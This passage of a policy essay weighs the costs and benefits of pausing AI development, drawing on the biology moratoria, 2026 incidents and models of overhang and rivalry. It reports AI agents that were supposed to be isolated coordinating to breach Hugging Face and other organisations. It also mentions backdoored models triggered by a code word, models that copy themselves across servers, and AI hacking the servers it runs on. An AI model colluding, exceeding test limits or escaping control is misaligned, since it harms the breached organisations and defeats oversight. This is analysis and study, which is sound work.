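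Evidence about how dangerous the research was came only after the pause, when laboratories went back to work. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recalled that the scientists at Asilomar had few data on which to base a defensible judgement. NIH loosened the guidelines in December 1978, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side, notes that the new version suggested putting the burden of proof on those who wanted special precautions. In July 1981 NIH exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used. By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health.

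Some of the change was therefore time-driven and some was technology-driven. Biologists could organise themselves while the experiments were on hold, but they had to do experiments to find out which rules they needed. They could do so safely because they began under containment and because the danger turned out to be slight. If the early fears had been right, learning this way could have done much more harm.

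Some biologists thought the caution was a mistake even then. At a January 1973 conference on laboratory hazards, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow cancer research and that scientists who believed in its purpose should accept some risk, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the history of science magazine Distillations. Watson turned out to be right that the danger was small, but he could not have shown it in 1974.

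Congress used its time less well. It held long hearings in 1977 and 1978, and a bill in each chamber cleared committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that the rules therefore bound only federally funded researchers. Most companies chose to follow them anyway. The system worked largely because NIH paid for the great majority of the research and could withhold its grants.

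Local politicians made more use of a pause in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, persuaded Harvard and MIT to stop their riskier recombinant DNA research while eight citizens studied it. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the council then let the research resume under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's. The pause made a small public body learn about a technical subject, and the body finished its work in months.

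The NIH committee also outlasted the problem it was built for. By the mid-1980s it was working out how to review gene therapy, the use of altered genes to treat patients, which had been a distant prospect in 1974. But having an institution didn't guarantee good oversight. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) records that NIH reduced the committee to an advisory role in 1997. Two years later a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial, and investigators found several failings in how researchers and officials had overseen such trials.

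### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind makes a virus more dangerous or better at spreading, often to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2014, several accidents at American government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, made officials reconsider this research. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to have this effect on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses.

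The pause lasted 38 months, more than five times as long as the moratorium of 1974. Officials commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, consulted an expert board and held public meetings. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The pause in funding had given both supporters and critics of the research a reason to want a framework.

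Over the next five years the review panel examined only a handful of proposals, because the agencies that funded research decided which ones to send it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that these agencies had no clear standard for choosing. The department also approved two influenza projects without announcing the approvals, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new review process was working.

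A broader policy followed in 2024 but barely took effect. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave his officials 120 days to replace the policy. NIH began to suspend or end the affected work, according to its notices from that May and June, which are listed in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Even with this pause in place, officials missed the deadline, and the White House didn't approve the replacement until 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

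The new policy is broader than the old framework. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that research institutions with federal funding must check all their life sciences work against the new criteria, not just work on a list of named germs. An independent body will review borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal support for up to five years. Agencies had up to 120 days to say how they would apply the policy, so it is too early to know whether the system works.

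Officials don't seem to have lacked time. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and points out that most of its seven categories of banned research appeared in a 2004 expert report. Officials had much of the analysis ten years before the first pause and 22 years before the final ban. COVID-19 and the dispute over whether it came from a laboratory probably did more to make them willing to act than another study would have.

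AI has begun to change biology policy too, though officials have decided to monitor the technology before regulating it. Research done purely on computers mostly remains outside the ban, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene an interagency group to track how AI and biology interact.

### How AI differs from biology

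Both biology pauses relied on public money. NIH could stop a university laboratory by withholding a grant, but no agency pays for the training runs at OpenAI or Google, so a government would need a law or the companies' consent to stop them. AI is easier to pause in one respect, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models and their data centres are big and visible, whereas many laboratories could do recombinant DNA work. A long pause would weaken this advantage if more companies became able to train such models.

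Far more money is also at stake in AI than was in recombinant DNA in 1974. There was already some commercial interest then, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant technique that November, in the middle of the moratorium. But the first companies were just starting, and products didn't arrive steadily until the mid-1980s, when NIH had already written its rules and relaxed most of them. AI companies already sell their models to hundreds of millions of people and spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing. Seven months without new models would cost them and their investors a great deal.

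Rivalry is the largest difference, although biology wasn't free of it. American and European biologists trusted one another enough to revise their rules together, but the Soviet Union was secretly using the new genetic techniques in a biological weapons programme. That programme broke a 1972 treaty the Soviet Union had signed. In 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban on biological weapons to its guidelines, but decided that the treaty already covered them. The "universal" moratorium had covered only scientists who worked in the open. An AI pause would have to deal with secret military work from the beginning, because Washington and Beijing already see AI as a source of military power.

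These differences make an AI pause less likely to be as quick and orderly as the one in 1974. The response to the AI incidents of 2026 is better evidence of whether governments would learn during a pause, since these differences have little bearing on that.

### From incident to inquiry in 2026

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on its own to complete a task. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages. Around 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

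The table shows how long various responses took after the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 1 week |
| METR publishes its investigation | 26 August | 6 weeks |
| Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Early September | 8 weeks |
| Six companies sign the voluntary White House Accord | 29 September | 11 weeks |
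| An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several AI companies | 30 September | 11 weeks |
| A federal law requires companies to report such incidents | None by early December | Nearly 5 months |

The table is only partly a chain of cause and effect. Hawley's inquiry fits, since it was about the breach. But Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the Commission's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it. Trump's June order on testing models before release came before the attack itself. Advances in AI still prompted the order, because officials were reacting to the newest models' hacking abilities before any prominent accident had happened.

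The midterm campaign was also under way that autumn, and candidates had their own reasons to talk about AI, so we can't be sure which of these steps would have happened without the incidents.

The companies changed first. Within weeks, both OpenAI and Anthropic had halted or restricted some of their own training and testing, which a later section discusses. The federal government mostly started asking questions. A senator or regulator who gets hold of internal documents may learn things that no published report contains, but an inquiry doesn't require the next company that has an incident to report it. By early December, nearly five months had passed without a binding federal rule, and the gain-of-function framework suggests that one could take years.

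A lag that long weakens the claim that a pause would leave institutions with nothing to learn from. Governments have not yet absorbed the lessons of existing systems. If companies stopped training more capable models for a year, officials could use the time to work out how 1,200 supposedly separate agents cooperated, and how such a test should be designed before anyone runs it again. Officials would eventually run out of such lessons, but probably not in the first year.

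The incidents also show that institutions can learn only from failures that someone notices and reports. The public heard of Anthropic's earliest breaches about three months after they happened, and more capable systems may produce failures that are harder to notice.

### Could AI make governments better?

AI might also improve institutions directly, by helping officials do their jobs. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that much of government is mental work, such as forecasting, drafting and weighing evidence, and that AI should therefore be able to change it a great deal.

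Shulman's main example is COVID-19. A well-informed adviser could have warned China's leaders early how much an uncontrolled outbreak would harm them. It could also have given local officials in Wuhan some protection, since an official who follows trusted advice is harder to blame for causing a panic. The US public health agency botched its own test for the virus and for a time kept others from using theirs. An adviser could have told the president about this and predicted how it would affect his chances of re-election. Shulman thinks the US government should have spent at least ten times as much on getting vaccines sooner, and that a credible public forecast would have made it embarrassing to spend less.

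Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. By Shulman's account, experts already knew that another pandemic was likely and that preparing for one was worth tens of billions of dollars a year, but politicians didn't spend the money. He argues that AI advice would change their incentives, because voters could see when a leader had ignored the best available estimate. He thinks that even 5 per cent of voters acting on such information could have an enormous effect on politics. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that an opposition party could ask its own AI adviser how to make the government fail. Shulman replied that this tactic depends on voters blaming the wrong people, which good advice would make less likely.

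Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, draws a different conclusion from the same expectation. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that AGI would probably change the nature of government, so it makes little sense to extend today's ageing institutions to cover it. He would rather wait and see which new designs become possible. One he hopes for is a much smaller state, in which AI does most of the technical administration and people make the political decisions. In 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He already held these views, but OpenAI benefits if governments wait.

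Ball also gives a technical reason for waiting. Today's models don't permanently learn new skills on the job. Developers might fix this by letting a model read an enormous record of its past work, in which case the rules wouldn't need to change much. Or they might build models that keep modifying themselves as they work, so a regulator who had tested one would know less about it as it changed. Ball doesn't want to write rules for one approach and then see developers adopt the other, because early rules are hard to undo.

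His own change of mind shows both kinds of learning. He opposed a Californian safety bill in 2024 but supported its successor in 2025, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model convinced him that superhuman mathematics and coding were close. But he also credits a better-drafted bill and months of talking to its supporters, neither of which depended on a new model.

### Would a delay postpone the help?

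If AI is going to improve government, delaying AI also delays that improvement. Governments would face any pandemic or war during the delay without the new tools, so the background risk would be higher than it could have been.

The effect on the transition itself is less obvious. It depends on how long governments have useful AI advisers before transformative AI arrives. If the advisers would come two years earlier, a pause that starts today delays both and leaves the two-year gap unchanged. A pause that starts after the advisers exist gives governments longer to learn to use them. Delay does harm here only if it holds back helpful systems more than dangerous ones, as a badly designed ban might.

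AI's dangerous abilities may also arrive before the ones that help institutions. In July 2026 AI agents could already break into a company's computers, but there was no AI adviser that both American parties trusted. Unlike hacking, advice has to be trusted to be useful. Shulman recognizes this problem. A minister who asks a chatbot how to regulate the company that made it has good reason to doubt the answer. A model can also behave well in every test and then work against its users when someone gives it a secret code word, and no method yet reliably detects this.

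He proposes that rival parties and countries should help to train or audit the systems they rely on. One side might also use a weaker model it trusts to cross-examine a stronger one it doesn't. He thinks trust will be hardest to establish early on, when one company or country is well ahead and won't let others inspect its best model. Those conditions are likely when transformative AI arrives, which is also when governments would need the advice most. Building an auditing system that opponents accept is slow political work, and a delay would allow more time for it.

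Wiblin argues, against Ball, that a government that waits for the problem to become clear may act too late, and that early rules would let officials see what goes wrong and adjust. Ball partly agrees. He supports preparing now where the threat is well defined, as with computer security and biological weapons, and requiring companies to disclose what they are doing. He and Wiblin disagree mostly about how often governments correct their mistakes. NIH revised its recombinant DNA guidelines repeatedly within six years, which supports Wiblin. But NIH was amending its own guidelines, and Congress would find it harder to amend a statute.

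Even good tools help only if officials use them, and Ball expects government to be slow to adopt them. According to Wiblin's published summary of the interview, Ball sees several obstacles. A question that an official types into a chatbot may count as a public record that anyone can request. Purchasing rules are cumbersome. An agency that has cut staff may have salary money left over, but can't move it to the technology budget, which pays for AI. Ball says the young staffers he knows all use AI anyway, often through personal accounts. He used it himself on the Action Plan to list every legal power the government had on a given issue.

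At present, records law, purchasing and budgets hold governments back from using AI, not the limits of the most advanced models. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, officials would need years to learn to use what exists, and a pause in training new models wouldn't stop them from learning. Congress could remove the obstacles during a pause, though it has already had the chance to do so.

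## What could get worse while the world waits?

During a pause, governments could hire inspectors and learn to use the AI they already have. Meanwhile, factories could keep making chips, a rival could catch up, and relations between the great powers could collapse. A delay gives problems like these more time to do damage, but it also postpones the harms that only advances in AI would cause.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

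Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want a global ban on advanced AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks the narrower question of whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they one day decide to.

Under the restraint Barnett has in mind, states would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the limit, and let rivals check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models as long as none was "catastrophically dangerous". He applies that term to a model that could cause a catastrophe, greatly help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

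This plan depends on training a model being much harder to hide than running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Barnett describes 15 ways the plan could become impractical and sorts them into four groups.

The first group of changes could make AI hardware harder to monitor. A handful of factories make almost all the best AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But smugglers and legal sellers are spreading chips more widely, and states might stockpile some before a ban or refuse to show inspectors the ones at military sites. Someone might also learn to fool the monitoring equipment. Rivals who no longer trusted it might have to switch their chips off and let each other verify that they were off, which would also end the economic benefits of existing AI.

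In the second group, the limit on training stops working. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, and estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, one chip would be enough after about ten and a half years at the slower rate, and after less than three at the faster one. Neither rate is certain to last that long, so it is very uncertain how long such a limit would be useful. Developers might also get around it by spreading a training run over many small clusters, or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. Few people can advance the frontier, so officials could track and interview them, but that would achieve much less once AI could do the research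 itself.

The third group begins when somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive, and training leaves copies on many chips. A developer who deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival government. If somebody published or stole the weights, governments would need to watch even small clusters. A model that could copy itself from server to server might be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet as countermeasures, and says that even these might fail.

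The last group of risks is political. The economy may come to depend on AI, and AI companies may become powerful enough to block restraint. Governments might refuse inspections or be unwilling to punish violations. Agreement would also get harder if more countries reached the frontier of AI development, or if the United States and China went to war.

Barnett rates how hard each change would be to reverse. The last column of the table is a rough classification that isn't in his paper. It assumes that a full pause stops the training of more capable models everywhere, along with the research behind them, but lets people make chips and use existing models. It also assumes that a slowdown includes tests strict enough to keep companies from building a catastrophically dangerous model.

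| Group | Pathway | Barnett's rating | When it can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips become too scattered to track | Difficult to reverse | Even in a full pause |
| Hardware | New chip production becomes too scattered to track | Difficult | Even in a full pause |
| Hardware | People learn to defeat chip monitoring | Reversible | Even in a full pause |
| Training limit | Developers train across many small clusters | Difficult | In a slowdown |
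| Training limit | Training needs less and less computing | Almost impossible | In a slowdown |
| Training limit | New kinds of AI, or longer computing per answer, bypass the limit | Almost impossible | In a slowdown |
| Training limit | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult | Even in a full pause |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one | Almost impossible | Only if AI advances freely |
| Dangerous models | Somebody releases or steals one | Almost impossible | Only if AI advances freely |
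| Dangerous models | One spreads by itself | Almost impossible | Only if AI advances freely |
| Politics | Society depends on AI and the public supports it | Difficult | Even in a full pause |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Reversible | Even in a full pause |
| Politics | States refuse inspection | Reversible | Even in a full pause |
| Politics | States won't enforce the rules | Reversible | Even in a full pause |
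| Politics | More countries matter, or the great powers fight | Difficult | Even in a full pause |

### Postponing restraint is not postponing AI

Suppose three more years of AI progress would make restraint impossible. A government that lets companies continue developing AI for two years before it acts has one year left. If development stops for those two years instead, the government still has three years when it resumes.

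Barnett's warning is about the first kind of waiting. On the classification above, a full pause would halt all five changes he considers almost impossible to reverse, because they all come from advances in AI. Nine of the 15 changes could continue, but he rates each of these as either reversible or difficult to reverse.

This result depends on what the pause covers. If it stopped large training runs but not research, training would keep getting cheaper. If a dangerous model already existed when the pause began, it could still be stolen. And if the major powers refused inspections, a global pause might never start. Untracked chips are a problem whatever the pause covers, because smuggling can continue without AI progress. A two-year pause during which nobody tracked chips could leave governments less able to enforce the next one.

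In the paper, Barnett mainly argues that governments should act early. He recommends that they find out where AI chips are, require location trackers on new ones, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. He also recommends that they fund technology that can tell training from ordinary use, make companies report capabilities and incidents, and build enough trust between Washington and Beijing for each to inspect the other. He says these measures "do not constitute a halt on AI development". They would be useful to a government that wanted to slow, steer or stop AI.

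In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reach a similar position without calling for a halt. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear.

Barnett's main reason for urgency is that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. That is a good reason to adopt measures with small downsides now, though some may have larger downsides than he suggests. For example, he would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent computing from large cloud providers instead, which could strengthen some of the companies whose influence he worries about.

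### Unused chips and methods

Some of the remaining dangers of waiting raise the transition risk *r* in the formula, often by changing the institutions in place when AI arrives. Others add to the background risk *h*. In the worked example, a year of background risk at 1 per cent lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.8 percentage points. A year of institutional decline at 1 per cent lowers it by only 0.2 points, because it raises the transition risk from 20 per cent to 20.2 per cent.

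A pause raises *r* if it creates an *overhang*, a stock of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them. In the most extreme case, a pause could last until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could govern it.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how large an overhang might become under one proposal. Plan A is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop improving AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. If the deal broke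 down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than without the deal, so one that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could finish within a day.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that ten times the computing power makes research five times faster. Gan's model of AI development assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of computing power. A hundredfold increase then makes research ten times faster, so the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Either pace would be far too fast for a government that takes months to investigate an incident. Much of the harm from an overhang would come from this speed, because officials would have to make the most important decisions almost immediately or leave them to whoever controlled the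 AI.

Banned algorithms can accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies could still invent new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. Over time, more countries and companies would have enough chips to attempt this, and each might move first for fear that another would.

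How much an overhang matters depends on what would have happened without the pause. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was 10 per cent and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, the pause could create a new danger.

The AI Futures Project proposes to make cheating ruinous by putting American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the United States. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out such an attack, because stopping the other from rebuilding would also mean destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

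Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of chips instead and letting software improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could still build more data centres, whereas few would agree to demolish the ones they had. The drawback is that very large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than better hardware does.

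After a pause, a company could use spare chips for safety research instead of faster AI development. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late would need only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its original path. It could put the rest into safety research. But someone would have to enforce this after the pause, and it wouldn't restrain a country that had already broken the deal.

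### A rival catches up

If the leading country pauses alone, it can lose its *lead*, the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present level. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. But Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index describes the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The two findings may be compatible, since a small difference in score can take months to make up. Published scores also leave out anything companies haven't released.

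AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The paper gives the longer figure because it assumes that Chinese companies rely heavily on American work. They train their models on the outputs of American ones and use methods that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would progress more slowly because they would have less and less left to copy.

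Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much difference copying makes. Let *u* be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research speed is constant, then

catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If a follower copies almost nothing, catching up takes as long as the original lead. If copying provides 80 per cent of its progress, *u* is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long, so a six-month lead allows a one-year pause. Gan took the six months and the year from the AI Futures Project, so the calculation shows how much copying those figures imply but doesn't confirm them.

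The leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's illustrative model, it stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research at the same level. This takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's computing, compared with half when it moves at full speed. The lead still shrinks, which leaves less room for a later pause.

A pause by both countries isn't completely safe either. The capability gap stays the same while both comply, but both keep adding chips, so the follower could catch up faster if it cheated. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

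Losing the lead changes which government and companies control transformative AI, so it can affect the institutional term *b* more than almost anything else. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. This position also suits the company's commercial interests. Forethought worries that Plan A would bring China almost level in computing and give it the latest published methods. If the deal then collapsed and China won the race, a single dictator could end up ruling the world. But Forethought calls this objection "far from decisive", because it expects Plan A to lower the risk of an AI takeover by much more.

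The harm from losing the American lead also depends on how accountable the American government remains. V-Dem's experts judge that checks on it have weakened. If that continued, everyone else would benefit less from the United States keeping its lead.

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could pause for part of its lead and speed up again if China got too close. China might also decide to slow down for its own safety. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so if they raced ahead, China might just steal each new system soon after it was finished. If the companies used a slowdown to improve security, the United States might have a larger lead later, when the systems were more powerful.

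A pause could give both China and the developers of open-weight models time to catch up. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. If closed developers stopped for even half a year and open developers didn't, anyone could be able to download a model with similar capability. Open developers might slow down too if they depend on copying the leaders.

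### The machinery of enforcement

Governments would need powers to enforce a long pause, and they could keep those powers after it ended. Barnett's plan involves tracking chips, inspecting data centres and interviewing researchers about their work. He suggests that if training across small clusters became practical, internet providers could look for suspicious traffic or intelligence agencies could hunt for secret projects.

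Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes the growth of a strong control apparatus and a more totalitarian future. He also warns that national security exemptions could move AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and more danger that somebody uses AI to seize power.

Bostrom puts no probability on any of this. Enforcement would have to become more intrusive as algorithms improved. If research continued at the rates Barnett cites, inspectors who started with giant data centres might have to check individual computers within three years, or not for ten. A pause that also stopped most research would keep inspections narrower, but the government would then be deciding what scientists may study.

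These powers could raise or lower *b*, since they add to capacity but may weaken accountability. If an oppressive regime made itself permanent before transformative AI arrived, the harm would count toward *h* instead, provided that "catastrophe" includes permanent tyranny.

One reply is to choose rules that are hard to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on how companies use their computing would apply to all of them equally. If assessors had to judge how risky each company was, a hostile government could use those judgements to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. Barnett suggests starting early, while most chips are still in a few large buildings. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors dealt with governments, so a system for monitoring researchers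 and private companies needs domestic checks as well.

### War and other dangerous technologies

A war between the United States and China could raise both *h* and *r*. Barnett expects that, if civilisation survived the war, the two governments would find it extremely hard to negotiate restraint, and that each might rush to build more powerful AI, hoping to gain a decisive military advantage.

Barnett doesn't estimate how likely such a war is, but we can compare the two effects using invented figures. Suppose the chance of war is 1 per cent a year, one such war in ten would end civilisation, and any other would raise the transition risk from 20 to 40 per cent. Waiting a year then raises the total risk by about 0.08 points through background risk and about 0.18 points through damaged institutions. Technical work at the rate in the worked example lowers it by 2 points in the same year. On these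 figures, the danger of war reduces the benefit of waiting only slightly, and more than two-thirds of the reduction comes from wars that humanity survives.

A pause might also change the likelihood of war. Bostrom thinks campaigning for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the competition, and that countries in a treaty might clash over accusations of cheating. But he also says systems close to AGI could raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war. A race would bring those systems sooner, so the added risk of war during a delay isn't by itself a reason to hurry. Whether a pause makes war more or less likely probably depends on whether both powers accept it.

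Other technologies mostly add background risk. Biologists could keep learning how to make dangerous pathogens while AI companies waited, and existing AI systems could help people misuse that knowledge. Bostrom lists longer exposure to such risks among the ways a pause could backfire.

In the worked example, a two-year wait would lose about 1.1 points if the danger is about 0.7 per cent a year, which is Alexander's rate, and 0.16 points if it is 0.1 per cent a year, the rate Trammell and Aschenbrenner used. Technical work would gain 3.8 points. The danger may grow as the technology improves, in which case later years of waiting would lose more than earlier ones.

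Safety research could reduce the part of this danger that comes from existing AI. In Gan's model, a year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger from a given system by almost two-thirds, though that rate is fitted to the AI Futures Project's guesses. Such research would do little about a pathogen developed without AI.

### When the death rate changes near AGI

Bostrom also considers what happens if ordinary life becomes more or less deadly around the time AGI becomes possible. Because he counts only people now alive, every death among them matters, including deaths from causes that don't threaten civilisation.

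His model has two stages. In the first, researchers work before AGI exists. In the second, AGI exists but its developers haven't yet deployed it widely, so researchers can study it directly. He assumes that safety improves very quickly for the first weeks or months of the second stage, fairly quickly for about another year, and then much more slowly.

In one case, the yearly risk of death doubles at the start of the second stage, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20. New bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a major war could cause such a rise. The best pause gets only modestly shorter. A fast start to safety work makes a short pause worthwhile even in a more dangerous world. By comparison, in Bostrom's simpler model, where safety improves at a constant 10 per cent a year, doubling the death rate cuts the best wait from 9.4 years to about 4.3 when the initial risk is 50 per cent.

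In the opposite case, the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before anyone deploys AGI. The best pause gets longer, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains still come early and the model discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, so people remain impatient even when they are unlikely to die. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, they would wait considerably longer if the AI was still very risky.

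An expected fall in the death rate can justify delaying AGI even before the fall happens. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. He says it might then make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, because the wait would add no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today.

He thinks a sudden change around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be for the worse. New treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people, whereas a weapon can kill as soon as somebody uses it. This is a reason to keep any pause short once near-AGI systems have dangerous uses. But the causes he has in mind, such as war and political breakdown, would also damage the institutions responsible for the launch, so a launch might be riskier just when people had more reason to hurry. His model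 doesn't include that damage.

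## Does it matter what kind of pause it is and when it comes?

A one-year pause could start tomorrow or on the day a company finishes building the first AGI, and the date affects how much researchers can learn during the year. The order to stop could come from the company itself, from Congress or from a treaty, which affects how long the pause can last and which institutions it strengthens.

### Saving the pause for later

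Shulman, the researcher who hopes AI will improve government, didn't sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He told 80,000 Hours that a pause helps most when AI is powerful and improving fast. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. At that point, having six months for safety work instead of two could make a huge difference, because AI systems might be able to hack the servers they run on. He also thinks clear evidence of such abilities would create far more political support for stopping.

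Shulman also thinks a voluntary pause may reduce the chance of a later one. If only the companies or countries most worried about extinction stop, the least worried ones catch up. The careful developers then have less of a lead, and so less room to slow down when it would do the most good. Shulman agreed with a simpler version of the argument from Wiblin, that for any given amount of public support, campaigners should ask for measures that add a lot of safety without greatly annoying people who don't share their fears. A six-month moratorium in 2023 would have annoyed many people for an uncertain gain. Shulman preferred rules that make companies report on the training of powerful models, because a government that knows what is happening can still step in later. He said he might have felt differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

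Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with the two-stage model described in the last section. In the model, safety work speeds up once AGI exists because researchers can run the real system in confinement, look for the ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Before then, they can only guess which methods will work on the real system. The fastest progress soon ends, so under a wide range of assumptions the best pause starts when AGI is ready and lasts months or a few years. In many cases it is best to reach AGI sooner, so that this productive period starts earlier.

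The advice to hurry towards AGI depends on counting only people now alive. But if safety work goes faster once researchers have the finished system, a late pause is worth more than an early one of the same length, whether or not we count future generations.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the AGI is when it is first built. Bostrom treats seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20 per cent risk fails 20 per cent of the time. These tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they are poor at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, since the first system passes nine times in ten and the second eight. The best plan is then to base the launch date on the test results. Developers should launch if the system keeps passing, usually within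 a year or two, and wait if it keeps failing.

All this assumes that someone can hold back a finished AGI for as long as the evidence requires, and a company with a rival three months behind may not be able to. A pause of several months is also too short for most governments to act, since the rules that came out of the two biology pauses took about two years in one case and three in the other. A late pause would therefore mainly help technical work, the *a* in the earlier formula, and institutions would have to do most of their learning before it began.

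### How the right moment could pass

Saving the pause for later works only if somebody recognises the right moment when it comes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. It proposes stopping before anyone has trained such a system. Afterwards, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive inspections. The acceleration in METR's November report had looked very unlikely even under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, which shows how easily people could miss the moment to pause.

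Diplomacy is slow too. In the 2023 debate, one supporter of an early pause noted that even narrow nuclear treaties between two countries take years to reach negotiations and another three or four years to conclude. States that waited for unmistakable evidence would probably be negotiating while transformative AI was arriving.

An early pause might also make a later one easier. Inspectors would get practice, regulators would find out which rules companies can evade, and rival governments would learn whether they can check on each other. If the pause ended on time, people who fear a permanent ban might be less alarmed by the next pause. But Bostrom warns that people may instead decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to repeat it. Even a failed campaign for a pause could make a later one harder, because the people who had warned of a catastrophe would lose credibility if none followed.

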